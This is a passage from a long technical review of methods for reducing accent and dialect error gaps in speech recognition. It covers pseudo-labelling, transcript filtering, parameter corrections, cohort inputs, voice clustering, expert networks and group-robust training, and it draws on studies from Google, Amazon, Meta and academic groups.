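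The student improved even though a model like its teacher got almost a third of these speakers' words wrong, which supports the argument that imperfect transcripts can be useful. But with human transcripts for all nine accents, the same recogniser reached 9.0% for the non-American speakers. The machine transcripts had delivered less than a fifth of that improvement. (AIPNet itself is a method for removing accent information from the network's internal signals. Combined with pseudo-labels, it lowered the figure only a little further, to 25.9%.)

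Das, Bodapati and colleagues (2021), in *Best of Both Worlds*, used untranscribed speech without pseudo-labels. Their method, adversarial training, adds a second network trained to identify the speaker's accent from the recogniser's internal signals. Training also adjusts the recogniser to make the accent harder to identify, in the hope that the information left in those signals will work for any accent. They report an average improvement of 33% across seven accents, with as little as 105 minutes of untranscribed speech from one of them, Philippine English.

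Very little of that improvement came from the untranscribed speech. The original recogniser was trained on audiobooks, while the test used sentences read by volunteers. Fine-tuning on transcribed American recordings of volunteers reading sentences lowered the average WER for the six other accents from 25.7% to 19.4%. Adding the untranscribed speech and the adversarial training lowered it to 19.3%. For Philippine English, this last step lowered the WER from 18.3% to 18.1%, on a test of only 379 recordings.

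### Google's 2023 study of African American English

The most direct industrial test of pseudo-labelling for an underserved dialect is Google's *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*. The team wanted to recognise short voice searches better, but the transcribed African American English (AAE) they had was mostly long interviews and videos. Their collection of transcribed searches contained very little AAE. Only 5% of the collection came from southern states, and a dialect classifier labelled 2% of that southern speech as AAE, or about one search in a thousand overall.

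The team built the classifier from a large network that had already learned general features of speech from YouTube. They trained it on about 20 hours of interviews with AAE speakers and 23 hours of AAE from YouTube, along with recordings of other American speakers. They cut the long recordings into pieces of 5 to 20 seconds to make them more like searches. The classifier scores each recording between 0 and 1, and the team treated scores of 0.7 or higher as AAE.

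They then applied the classifier to untranscribed searches from southern regions where AAE is common and from the 70 most populous metropolitan areas, some of which overlap with those regions. This gave them 2.8 million recordings from the South and 5.6 million from the cities, together about 1.8% of the untranscribed pool. A teacher model with 600 million parameters, which could use both earlier and later audio, transcribed all 8.4 million. The team describe no step for discarding doubtful transcripts. The student was a live recogniser with 120 million parameters and no access to later audio. It had already trained on ordinary searches, some transcribed by humans and some by the teacher, before the team fine-tuned it on the new AAE recordings.

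People transcribed the test recordings. The main test compared AAE from the South with speech from regions where mainstream American English predominates. The second used recordings from the 70 metropolitan areas. The third used only two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both groups' speech, much as Koenecke and colleagues had done in 2020.

| Test | AAE WER, before and after | Comparison WER, before and after | Relative gap, before and after |
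|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 6.5% to 6.0% | 5.2% to 5.2% | 25.0% to 15.4% |
| Metropolitan areas | 6.6% to 6.4% | 4.3% to 4.4% | 53.5% to 45.4% |
| Matched phrases | 2.1% to 1.8% | 1.2% to 1.3% | 75.0% to 38.5% |

The result on the main test depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. At the rate used for the original model, fine-tuning lowered the AAE error rate only to 6.2% and raised the comparison group's to 5.3%. With a learning rate one third as high, the AAE error rate fell to 6.0% and the comparison group's returned to 5.2%. The smaller adjustments probably let the network keep more of what it had learned from other speakers.

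For an AAE speaker, the improvement on the main test is one fewer wrong word in every 200. The fall in the relative gap looks larger, but it is sensitive to rounding because the published error rates have only one decimal place. Values that round to 6.0% and 5.2% could give a gap from about 13% to 17%. The team give no margins of error.

The metropolitan result is weaker. The error rate for AAE speakers fell by 0.2 percentage points, and the gap narrowed partly because the comparison group's error rate rose. Had that group stayed at 4.3%, the gap would have fallen to 48.8% instead of 45.4%. The gap was also much larger at the start than in the main test, mainly because the comparison speakers had a lower error rate.

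AAE recognition also improved on the matched phrases, which suggests that the student model had learned something about pronunciation. In the team's examples, the original model transcribed "car" as "cough" and "clothes" as "close", and the fine-tuned model got both right. But the test covered only 2,567 short phrases, so an improvement of 0.3 points is roughly 20 words. About a third of the reduction in the gap came from the model making more errors on the comparison group's speech.

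Google's result is stronger evidence than Amazon's 2022 experiment that the choice of speakers helped, because Google's student model had already trained on a stronger teacher's transcripts before fine-tuning. Training on the southern recordings alone also narrowed the main gap more than training on the larger metropolitan set. The main weakness is that the same classifier helped choose both the training and test recordings, so the benefit may be smaller for AAE speakers it fails to identify.

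### Later work

Four days after the Google study appeared, the company announced that it would also collect new speech, in a joint project with Howard University to build a high-quality AAE dataset (Heldreth, 2023, *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*). By June 2025, the project had produced 600 hours of speech from 32 states. Howard University owns the recordings and is initially sharing them with researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, while Google may use them to improve its products.

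The project's reasons for collecting this speech suggest that natural AAE may be scarce even where untranscribed recordings are plentiful. According to Howard University, speech data contains little natural AAE because many Black users have learned to change how they talk to voice technology. A classifier that searches Google's recordings can find AAE only where speakers used it. Even a very large collection of voice searches may therefore contain few examples of how these speakers talk at home, and a student model trained on it may improve less on their natural speech than on their searches.

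Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) later tested pseudo-labelling on other accents in *Pseudo2Real*, fine-tuning Whisper-small on English speech from people with ten African language backgrounds. The average WER was 54.9% before fine-tuning, 47.2% with machine transcripts and 41.0% with human ones. However, fine-tuning on human transcripts of other African accents, without any speech from the target accent, gave 48.6%. This method did at least as well as machine transcripts for nine of the ten accents, and the lower average with machine transcripts was due entirely to Hausa.

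The likely reason is that the teacher in this experiment was the same model as the student, so its transcripts had little to add. Lin and colleagues also tried larger versions of Whisper as teachers for five of the accents. Their results and those of the other accent studies are easier to compare by asking how much of the improvement from human transcripts the machine transcripts achieved:

share achieved = (WER before − WER with machine transcripts) / (WER before − WER with human transcripts)

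In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2020) used four models together as the teacher. On clear audiobook recordings, they reported that training on the teacher's transcripts closed 59.3% of the gap in error rate between a baseline model and one trained on correct transcripts of the same audio. For accented speech, this share varies widely.

| Experiment | WER before | With machine transcripts | With human transcripts | Share achieved |
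|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, eight non-American accents | 31.8% | 27.8% | 9.0% | 18% |
| Lei and colleagues, Indian accents, weakest model | 14.9% | 12.7% | 9.1% | 38% |
| Lei and colleagues, Indian accents, stronger model | 12.0% | 11.3% | 10.5% | 48% |
| Lin and colleagues, five African accents, teacher same as student | 53.2% | 46.0% | 41.9% | 64% |
| Lin and colleagues, same accents, Whisper-large as teacher | 53.2% | 45.0% | 41.9% | 73% |
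| Lin and colleagues, same accents, Whisper-medium as teacher | 53.2% | 42.7% | 41.9% | 93% |

The studies used different models, accents and amounts of speech, and Lei and colleagues' figures are for filtered transcripts, so their results can't be compared closely. The three results from Lin and colleagues are more informative because only the teacher changed. With the best teacher, machine transcripts were nearly as useful as human ones, even for speakers whose words the original student got wrong more than half the time. The largest teacher was not the best, so a developer could not have chosen by size alone. Comparing the teachers would require at least a small set of human transcripts from the speakers concerned.

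## The objection that machine transcripts pass on the teacher's errors

Critics argue that pseudo-labelling could widen the gap it is meant to close, because it depends on the teacher's accuracy and recognisers most often mistranscribe underserved speakers. A teacher that consistently transcribed "car" as "cough", an example from Google's 2023 study of African American English (AAE), would train the student towards the wrong word. Better-served speakers would get accurate transcripts, so recognition of their speech would improve.

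### How wrong labels affect each group

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, put this argument into mathematical form. They studied classifiers, which assign each example to one of a fixed set of categories, and compared groups using a measure they call the benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudo-labels − baseline accuracy) / (accuracy with human labels − baseline accuracy)

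A group's benefit ratio is the change in accuracy from pseudo-labels divided by the change that human labels for the same examples would have produced. Suppose a baseline model, trained only on the few examples that people have labelled, classifies 90% of group A's examples correctly. Pseudo-labels raise this to 94%, and human labels would have raised it to 95%, so group A's ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose also that the baseline accuracy for group B is 60%, pseudo-labels lower it to 57%, and human labels would have raised it to 80%. Group B's ratio is then −3/20, or −0.15. The share of the improvement from human transcripts that machine transcripts achieve is calculated the same way, with word error rate in place of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues consider a method fair if every group has the same benefit ratio.

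Their theorem explains how a group can end up with a negative ratio. It covers a simple form of the procedure, in which the baseline model trains on n human-labelled examples, labels U more, and a new model then trains on all N of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new model's error rate on a group is no higher than

e × U/N + s + √(2 ln(4/δ) / N)

The term e is the baseline model's error rate on the group, so e × U/N is the proportion of wrong labels in the combined training set. Zhu and colleagues identify this as the main source of unequal gains. The term s measures how uncertain the pseudo-labels are. It is above zero when a method keeps labels such as "70% dog, 30% cat", and zero when the method always keeps only the most likely answer. The square root is the error from learning from a limited sample, and it shrinks as N grows.

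For a model trained on human labels alone, the limit contains no wrong labels, but n replaces N under the square root, which makes that term larger. Pseudo-labels therefore reduce the sampling error at the price of some wrong labels. If s is the same in both cases, the estimated benefit ratio is

1 − (e × U/N) / (√(2 ln(4/δ) / n) − √(2 ln(4/δ) / N))

If two groups each have 1,000 human-labelled examples and 99,000 pseudo-labelled ones, and δ is 0.05, the pseudo-labelled examples lower each group's sampling term from 0.094 to 0.009. The estimated benefit ratio is about 0.4 for a group where the baseline model gets 5% of examples wrong, and about −0.4 for one where it gets 12% wrong. The break-even error rate is 8.5%. A group with fewer human labels has more sampling error to remove, so its break-even rate is higher, but its baseline error rate is usually higher too.

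These formulas compare worst-case limits, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size. Zhu and colleagues also describe their two-stage procedure as a worst case, because most real methods keep updating the labels as the model improves.

Their experiments still showed the predicted pattern. In one, a model sorted photographs into ten categories after seeing 25 labelled examples of each. Pseudo-labelling steadily improved its accuracy on cars, which was already high, while its accuracy on dogs stayed low. When half the categories had only 12 labelled examples each, accuracy on dogs fell below its starting point.

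Zhu and colleagues also tested a possible solution on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. They split the comments into eight groups by toxicity and by the ethnic identity each comment mentioned.

| Training data | Lowest benefit ratio | Highest benefit ratio | Standard deviation | Groups made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels, unbalanced | −13.8% | 29.5% | 19.3 | 3 |
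| 400, human-labelled comments balanced | −11.3% | 33.9% | 17.3 | 2 |
| 400, all comments balanced | −7.4% | 40.6% | 15.3 | 1 |
| 800, all comments balanced | 3.9% | 25.0% | 7.6 | 0 |

Balancing here means oversampling, or drawing examples from the smaller groups more often. It helped, but about two-thirds of the fall in the standard deviation came from doubling the number of human labels. The average ratio rose slightly, from 12% to 15%, so the groups did not become more equal merely because the best-served ones did worse.

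The effect is probably weaker in speech recognition than in classification, because a transcript with one wrong word in ten still has nine useful ones, whereas a wrong category makes the whole example wrong. In the theorem, the model also labels its own training data, so e is both the group's starting error rate and the error rate of its labels. With a separate teacher, these two rates can differ widely.

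### Evidence from ten African accents

The *Pseudo2Real* experiments of Lin and colleagues come close to the theorem's conditions, because the teacher and the student were the same model in the main experiments. They fine-tuned Whisper-small and the smaller Whisper-tiny, which has 39 million parameters. The table gives the average word error rate (WER) across ten African accents of English.

| Fine-tuning data | Whisper-tiny | Whisper-small |
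|---|---|---|
| None | 106.5% | 54.9% |
| Human transcripts, other African accents | 88.2% | 48.6% |
| Machine transcripts | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Machine transcripts, filtered by confidence | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| Machine transcripts, rewritten by a text model | 83.8% | 55.6% |
| Machine transcripts, then a correction to the student | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| Human transcripts, same accent | 62.6% | 41.0% |

Fine-tuning Whisper-tiny on machine transcripts of a speaker's own accent worked no better than fine-tuning it on human transcripts of other accents. It also made recognition worse for Yoruba speakers, whose WER rose from 94.8% to 112.3%. The rise is unlikely to be a fluke of a small test, because the Yoruba test set was the largest of the ten, with 648 recordings. A shortage of audio does not explain it either, because Yoruba speakers supplied 14,369 training recordings, more than any other group,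 and fine-tuning on human transcripts of those recordings lowered the WER to 56.1%. But the teacher's mistakes were not the only problem, since fine-tuning on human transcripts of other accents also raised the Yoruba WER, to 105.0%.

Lin and colleagues give examples of mistakes passing from teacher to student. In one training recording, the teacher turned "survived" into "as a vif". The student later transcribed "survives" as "is a vice". The teacher ended another transcript with "full stop", which was not in the human transcript, and the student added "full stop" to the end of a different test sentence.

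The results for Whisper-small are less alarming. Training on its own transcripts lowered the WER for all ten accents, even though it got more than half the words wrong before fine-tuning. The theorem implies that labels this bad should have done harm. The student must still learn something from transcripts that are mostly wrong, perhaps about vocabulary and recording conditions as well as accent.

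The published error rates show that machine transcripts came closer to matching the benefit of human transcripts for accents that Whisper-small already recognised well. They achieved an average of 66% of the improvement from human transcripts for the five accents it recognised best at the start, and 44% for the five it recognised worst. The pattern is weak, since there are only ten accents and the best-recognised one, Afrikaans, got a below-average 42%.

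### Filtering out bad transcripts

An obvious response is to discard the transcripts most likely to be wrong. Confidence scores are the easiest way to choose them, but in Lin and colleagues' experiments, filtering by confidence raised Whisper-small's average WER from 47.2% to 48.8%. The whole increase came from Hausa speakers, whose WER rose from 58.2% to 78.3%. For the other nine accents, filtering lowered the average from 46.0% to 45.5%.

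A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its label is correct when it has never learned the right answer. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (2026) gives an example from a related task, identifying a speaker's accent. One teacher could identify only six second-language accents, and another could also identify British and Singaporean English. Both labelled a pool of recordings that included British and Singaporean speakers, and only labels with at least 95% confidence were used for training. The six-accent teacher had no correct label for those speakers, yet 2,606 of its labels passed the threshold, compared with 1,037 from the eight-accent teacher.

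Comparing transcripts from several recognisers is more reliable than filtering by confidence. In *Better Semi-supervised Learning for Multi-domain ASR Through Incremental Retraining and Data Filtering*, Carofilis, Rangappa and colleagues (2025) transcribed 100 hours of telephone conversations with three models and kept the segments where the transcripts differed by less than 5% of characters on average. This cut the WER of the machine transcripts from 22.9% to 5.6% but left only 17.7 hours. In a separate test on call-centre recordings, student models trained on segments chosen this way reached a WER of 10.8%, compared with 11.3% for segments chosen at random. In a simpler version of the training, choosing by confidence barely beat random choice (13.8% against 13.9%).

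Carofilis and colleagues do not report results by accent, and a filter like theirs could work against underserved speakers. Three recognisers are most likely to give the same transcript for speech they all handle well, so the filter would keep the recordings of an underserved group that sound most like everyone else's. If all three were trained on data with little of the group's speech, they might also give the same wrong word.

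Some developers instead filter by perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds the text. Lei and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for accented speech. An accent changes how a sentence sounds but usually not what it means. When a recogniser fails to identify the sounds, it often outputs a likely sentence in place of the one spoken, and a filter based only on the text will accept it.

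Their experiment with Indian-accented English supports this for a weak recogniser. Fine-tuning on the machine transcripts with the lowest perplexity raised its WER from 14.9% to 15.4%, whereas fine-tuning on transcripts that passed the researchers' own checks lowered it to 12.7%. For a stronger recogniser, the two filters gave 11.4% and 11.3%, so the choice of filter made little difference.

Lei and colleagues' checks compare each transcript with the sound of the recording. The recogniser transcribes every recording up to 28 times, once normally and the other times with small random changes to its parameters or with the recording's pitch or speed altered. Separate networks convert the recording and each transcript into lists of 1,024 numbers, which are similar when speech and text have the same meaning. A small network estimates each transcript's WER from these lists. An alternative transcript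 goes into the training set only if it beats the normal one by a wide margin on both the estimated WER and the match with the recording. If several qualify, the method uses the one with the lowest estimated WER, and if none does, it leaves the recording out.

They also tried a harder case, in which the available recordings came from speakers unlike those in the test. The test speakers were second-language speakers with six different first languages. The training recordings came from VCTK, a collection of 110 English speakers with various accents, which Lei and colleagues describe as acoustically simpler.

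| Fine-tuning data from VCTK | WER, weaker recogniser | WER, stronger recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 15.3% |
| 30,000 human transcripts | 26.0% | 16.4% |
| 30,000 machine transcripts | 32.7% | 17.2% |
| Machine transcripts with low perplexity | 25.2% | 15.3% |
| Machine transcripts that passed the checks | 22.2% | 15.3% |

Training on unfiltered machine transcripts raised the weaker recogniser's WER by almost 10 points. Training on human transcripts of the same recordings raised it by 3, so roughly a third of the increase came from using the wrong speakers and the rest from errors in the transcripts. For the stronger recogniser, using the wrong speakers did more harm than the transcript errors.

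The checks prevented this damage but brought only a small benefit. For the stronger recogniser, both filters kept fewer than 500 of the 30,000 recordings and did not change the WER. Filtering was safe in this case mainly because it left very little to learn from. Lei and colleagues also used the test recordings, without their transcripts, to choose which training recordings to consider. A developer could not do this for speakers who have yet to use the system.

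### Correcting the student

If the teacher gets a sound wrong nearly every time, discarding transcripts cannot help, because few correct examples of that sound remain. Lin and colleagues therefore tried to undo the effect of the mistakes after training.

Their method needs some other accents, which they call the source, with both human and machine transcripts. They fine-tune one copy of the recogniser on the human transcripts and another on the machine transcripts of the same recordings. The two copies differ only because of the transcripts, so subtracting one set of parameters from the other gives an estimate of what the machine's mistakes did to the model:

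correction = parameters after human transcripts − parameters after machine transcripts

They then fine-tune a third copy on machine transcripts of the target accent and add the correction to it:

corrected model = parameters after machine transcripts of the target accent + λ × correction

Lin and colleagues divided the ten accents into two sets of five and used each set in turn as the source for the other. They set λ, which controls the strength of the correction, using only the source accents, so the method needs no human transcripts of the target accent. However, it assumes that the teacher makes similar mistakes on both sets. Values of 0.2 or 0.3 generally worked best, and much larger ones made recognition worse.

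For Whisper-tiny, the correction lowered the average WER from 89.3% to 57.7%, which was better than training on human transcripts of the target accent (62.6%). Many of Whisper-tiny's errors are extra words that nobody said. At least for Twi, the correction mostly stopped the model from adding such words and did little to help it tell one word from another. The model trained on human transcripts inserted 670 words on the Twi test set and the corrected model inserted 262, but they substituted almost the same number (251 and 238). The Twi test set has only 58 recordings, and four of the other nine test sets have fewer than 100.

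Whisper-small is a more useful test because it adds fewer words. The correction lowered its average WER from 47.2% to 45.0%. For nine of the accents, WER fell from 46.0% to 41.3%, close to the 39.7% achieved with human transcripts. But for Hausa it rose from 58.2% to 78.0%. Fine-tuning on human transcripts of the same source accents had also made Hausa worse, so the correction may have carried over something about those accents that did not suit Hausa speakers. A developer could not have detected this increase without human transcripts of Hausa-accented speech.

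A more elaborate version groups the source speakers by voice, calculates a correction for each of eight groups and averages the corrections. With Whisper-large as the teacher, this lowered Whisper-small's average over five accents from 45.3% to 41.9%, mainly by limiting the damage to Hausa and Swahili. With Whisper-medium as the teacher, the average was 40.5%, but Lin and colleagues give two different figures for the simpler correction with that teacher (40.5% and 43.1%), so it is unclear whether grouping the speakers helped.

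### Whether a better teacher avoids the problem

Supporters of pseudo-labelling can reply that these failures come from models training on their own transcripts, and that in practice a company would use a teacher that is clearly better than the student on the speakers concerned. The theorem's logic supports this reply. In the example above, the group with a 12% baseline error rate had an estimated benefit ratio of about −0.4. If a separate teacher labelled that group's data with a 3% error rate, the same formula would give about 0.65.

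Lin and colleagues tested larger teachers on five of the accents. With Whisper-tiny as the student, the average WER was 93.2% before fine-tuning and 77.3% after fine-tuning on its own transcripts. Larger teachers brought it to 74.4% (Whisper-base), 58.4% (Whisper-small), 55.7% (Whisper-medium) and 65.2% (Whisper-large). The teacher needs to be much better than the student. Whisper-base, the next size up, raised the WER for Zulu speakers from 79.0% to 82.8%, while the three largest teachers improved recognition for all five accents. Lin and colleagues did not try them on Yoruba, the accent that suffered most from self-labelling.

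The experiments with unfiltered transcripts fit this account fairly well. (Lei and colleagues' recognisers appear to have transcribed their own training data.)

| Group and student | Teacher | WER before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Indian accents, weaker recogniser | Same as student | 14.9% to 30.1% |
| Indian accents, stronger recogniser | Same as student | 12.0% to 12.5% |
| Yoruba accent, Whisper-tiny | Same as student | 94.8% to 112.3% |
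| Ten African accents, Whisper-small | Same as student | 54.9% to 47.2% |
| Five African accents, Whisper-tiny | Whisper-medium | 93.2% to 55.7% |
| AAE, Google | Larger, and can use later audio | 6.5% to 6.0% |
| Bottom cohort, Amazon | More accurate on both cohorts | 5.0% lower in relative terms |

Every case of harm in the table involved a model that transcribed its own training data, though self-labelling did not always cause harm. Amazon's teacher met the condition best because, according to Dheram and colleagues, it had a lower WER than the original recogniser for both cohorts and a smaller relative gap between them. Google's *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* does not report the teacher's error rate on AAE. The student improved on AAE after training on the teacher's transcripts, which suggests the teacher was better at it, but outsiders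 cannot check by how much.

Neither company tried a weaker teacher or trained a student on human transcripts of the same recordings. Their results therefore show that pseudo-labelling can help an underserved group when the teacher is strong, but not how much more it would have helped if the teacher had made no mistakes. Both gains were modest, so the difference could be large.

A lower overall WER may also hide mistakes that matter for a dialect. A strong teacher uses context to recognise unfamiliar pronunciation, but context can mislead it when the grammar is unfamiliar. If an AAE speaker says "she happy", a teacher trained mostly on standard English may write "she's happy" because that is the more likely sentence. The student would then learn to add a word the speaker left out. Neither the Amazon nor the Google paper breaks down errors by grammatical feature.

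Checking a teacher for such mistakes takes reliable human transcripts of the group's speech, which are harder to obtain than one might expect.

### Human transcribers disagree too

At Amazon, three people transcribed each recording independently. If at least two of them wrote the same thing, that became the official transcript, and if all three differed, a fourth person decided. Dheram and colleagues compared how often all three transcribers differed for their two cohorts.

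| | All three agreed | Two agreed | All three differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cohort | 51.0% | 32.2% | 16.9% |
| Bottom cohort | 40.5% | 33.4% | 26.2% |

They report that two randomly chosen transcribers disagreed on 37.3% of bottom-cohort recordings and 27.6% of top-cohort ones. Both figures look too low, because when two transcribers agree and a third does not, two of the three possible pairs disagree, but the published figures count only one. Counting both gives 48.5% and 38.4%. The bottom cohort's speech was harder to transcribe by either calculation, and Dheram and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped speakers by the sound of their voices.

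They suggest that transcribers, like recognisers, may have had too little exposure to the bottom cohort's speech. They did not test this, and noisier recordings could also cause disagreement, although they did compare noise levels between the cohorts to rule out noise as a source of the recognition gap.

If they are right, human transcripts are a less reliable standard for these speakers than for others. Some of the errors counted against the recogniser in a test will be the transcriber's, and a student trained on human transcripts will learn from people's mistakes instead of a machine's. A vote among three people removes individual slips, but not mistakes that most transcribers share. If two of them turn "she happy" into "she's happy", the official transcript will be wrong, and a recogniser that makes the same change will be marked correct.

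The natural solution is to employ transcribers who know the variety. The largest public set of such transcripts for AAE is the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which consists of interviews transcribed and corrected by researchers familiar with AAE. Mojarad and Tang give its size as about 159.5 hours, with 222 main speakers. That is tiny beside the millions of recordings that Google's teacher transcribed, but more than enough to measure a teacher's error rate on conversational AAE. It is less informative about voice searches, which are much shorter and use different vocabulary. Even careful transcribers who know the dialect may spell the same word differently, because AAE has fewer fixed spelling conventions than standard English.

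Even a few hours of good transcripts can improve training. Carofilis and colleagues mixed 4.5 hours of human-transcribed calls into almost 1,000 hours of machine-transcribed ones. Leaving out those 4.5 hours raised the WER by 5.3%. Most developers could afford the same amount of speech from an underserved group, transcribed by people who know the variety, but none of these studies measured how that would affect an accent gap.

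*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research on AAE and speech technology, found that few studies ask the community to check a system after training it. Howard University and Google involved Black communities more closely in collecting 600 hours of AAE speech. The team held events in several cities with local Black panellists, discussed data privacy and other concerns, and then invited people to contribute recordings over three weeks. Howard University does not say in its announcement who transcribed the recordings or whether the transcribers spoke AAE.

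## The case for changing the model or the training objective instead

Oversampling and pseudo-labelling both change the training data. Some researchers think that changing the model or the training objective could serve all speakers better with the same data. An ordinary recogniser uses one set of parameters for every accent, so it must compromise between accents that pronounce the same word differently. Giving the network information about the speaker's group could reduce that compromise. Developers can also keep the same network and change the training objective to give the most weight to the group with the highest loss.

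### Cohort labels as an extra input

Dheram and colleagues tested a cohort input alongside oversampling in Amazon's 2022 experiments. A recogniser receives a list of numbers that describes the sound in each short slice of a recording. They added two more numbers to every list, one for each cohort, and set the speaker's cohort to 1 and the other to 0. The first layer of the network then computes, in simplified form,

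W × sound + U × cohort + b

where W, U and b are parameters that training adjusts. Since one of the two cohort numbers is always 1 and the other 0, the middle term adds one set of constants for bottom-cohort speakers and another for everyone else. The network can therefore interpret the same sound differently for the two cohorts, while all its other parameters still learn from everybody's speech.

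| Recogniser | Relative gap | Bottom cohort's WER | Top cohort's WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | | |
| Oversampling with pseudo-labels | 46.2% | 5.0% lower | 1.6% higher |
| Cohort input | 38.5% | 10.0% lower | 1.6% higher |
| Both | 40.0% | 9.0% lower | 1.6% higher |

The cohort input reduced the bottom cohort's errors by twice as much as oversampling did, with the same loss of accuracy for the top cohort and no extra data. The bottom cohort still supplied only 0.8% of the training examples, so part of the gap must have come from the original recogniser making poor use of the recordings it already had.

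Combining the two methods brought no further gain, which surprised Dheram and colleagues. They suggest that ZIP codes are too rough a guide to accent. To check, they trained a classifier to predict a speaker's cohort from audio. At a threshold of 0.75, it assigned only 40% of the extra bottom-cohort speech to the bottom cohort. If the rest sounded like the top cohort, adding it would have blurred the difference that the cohort input was supposed to mark.

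This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The recogniser with only the cohort input relied on the same ZIP codes, yet it had the smallest gap. Dheram and colleagues do not report a training run using just the 40%, which would have tested the explanation directly. The two methods may correct many of the same errors. The difference between 38.5% and 40.0% is also too small to need much explanation, given that the test set has two hours of speech from the bottom cohort.

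A recogniser with a cohort input needs the label every time someone speaks. Amazon could estimate a ZIP code from the device's location, but many services lack this information or may not use it. A speaker who moves house could also get a different label without any change in accent.

The recogniser can avoid this problem by predicting the dialect label itself. *Efficient Dialect-Aware Modeling and Conditioning for Low-Resource Taiwanese Hakka Speech Processing* (2026) describes a system that uses the true dialect during training and its own prediction after training. The Arabic recogniser in *GigaSpeech 3* (2026) outputs a dialect marker before the transcript, so a wrong marker can affect every word in the transcript.

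Developers can also withhold the label for part of the training. *Omnilingual ASR* gave its model the language code in only half of the training batches. The trained model worked with or without the code, and without it did almost as well as a model that had never received one.

Training a recogniser to identify accents as a side task is less dependable. The 2026 survey by Lin and colleagues cites one study in which this improved recognition of every English accent but did not consistently narrow the gaps between them. In another study, on Spanish, the side task helped the worst-recognised accent most with one network design but raised error rates for all accents with another.

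### Clusters of similar voices

In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition Through Unsupervised Clustering*, Veliche and Fung (2023) at Meta trained a recogniser with an extra input that did not require collecting anyone's location, ethnicity or accent. They started with 22,000 hours of transcribed public Facebook videos, cut into ten-second pieces. A separate network, trained to tell celebrities' voices apart, turned each piece into 192 numbers describing the voice. A standard algorithm then sorted the pieces into 50 clusters of similar voices, and the recogniser received each piece's cluster number as the extra input during training.

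For a random 10% of the training examples, Veliche and Fung replaced the cluster number with a code for "unknown". After training, they gave every recording that code. The recogniser therefore needs no information about the speaker and avoids the delay of analysing each voice before transcribing it. In an experiment, using the correct cluster numbers instead lowered error rates by about another 5% in relative terms.

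They tested the method on 48,000 voice commands from 867 people. WER fell for every group they reported, including these:

| Speakers | Ordinary model | Cluster model | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.65% | 8.31% | 3.9% |
| White | 6.15% | 5.79% | 5.9% |
| Native, north-eastern US | 7.25% | 6.90% | 4.8% |
| Native, southern US | 7.42% | 6.86% | 7.5% |
| Native, outside the US | 11.16% | 10.36% | 7.2% |
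| Non-native | 8.52% | 8.44% | 0.9% |

Recognition improved for Black speakers but improved more for white speakers, so the relative gap between them widened slightly, from 40.7% to 43.5%. The gap between non-native speakers and native speakers from the north-eastern US also widened, from 17.5% to 22.3%. The gap between native speakers from outside the US and the north-eastern group narrowed, from 53.9% to 50.1%.

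Meta's announcement of the method, *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* (2023), reports a 10% relative improvement and says that accents benefited most. The voice-command results only partly support that, because no accent group improved by more than 7.5% and non-native speakers hardly improved at all. The method improved the recogniser, but it's hard to call it a remedy for accent gaps.

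The clusters may not have captured accent very well. When Veliche and Fung plotted samples of speech, men and women formed the most distinct groups. British and Australian speakers separated from non-native speakers, but regional US accents overlapped. Veliche and Fung also did not train a comparison model with randomly assigned cluster numbers, which would have shown whether the grouping mattered or any extra input of this kind would have helped.

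### Separate parts of the network for different accents

With only a single extra input, the network can't vary its processing much between accents. Some newer designs add several small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes to processing a recording.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned a mixture-of-experts recogniser on 100 hours of speech in five accents (American, Australian, Canadian, English and Scottish). They assigned one expert to each accent and at first steered the router towards the matching expert. They then removed the accent labels and let the router select experts without them, so the finished recogniser doesn't need labels. Each expert also produced its own transcript during training, which rewarded the router for favouring experts that transcribed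 well.

Lee and colleagues tested it on those five accents and on nine others, including Indian, Irish and Singaporean English. The relative gap here compares the average for the nine with the average for the five.

| Network size | Five training accents, WER | Nine other accents, WER | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13.3% to 9.4% | 25.2% to 20.7% | 89% to 120% |
| Medium | 8.9% to 6.9% | 19.8% to 16.5% | 122% to 139% |
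| Large | 6.9% to 5.5% | 17.3% to 12.5% | 151% to 127% |

Everyone benefited, including speakers whose accents were missing from the fine-tuning data. The absolute gap narrowed at all three network sizes, but the relative gap narrowed only for the largest. The gains also varied widely. With the largest network, WER fell from 19.8% to 12.2% for Hong Kong speakers but only from 18.5% to 16.8% for Indian speakers.

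Accent labels accounted for less than half of the large network's improvement on the nine other accents. Adding experts without labels lowered WER by 1.9 points, using labels to guide the router lowered it by another 1.2, and making each expert produce a transcript lowered it by the remaining 1.7.

Sharing between accents seems to matter as much as specialisation. In *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025) added a small set of parameters to Whisper-small for each of six second-language accents, leaving the original parameters unchanged. When the speaker's accent was unknown, averaging all six sets gave a WER of 11.77%, compared with 12.21% for ordinary fine-tuning and 13.77% for the original model. When the accent was known, results improved further, and were best when the matching set had half the weight and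 the other sets shared the rest. Using the matching set alone was worse than averaging all six.

### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the objective and leaves the network's design alone. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

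minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_K

where L_g is the average loss of group g. (Other changes to the objective have different aims, such as elastic weight consolidation, which limits how much fine-tuning alters parameters that earlier training relied on.)

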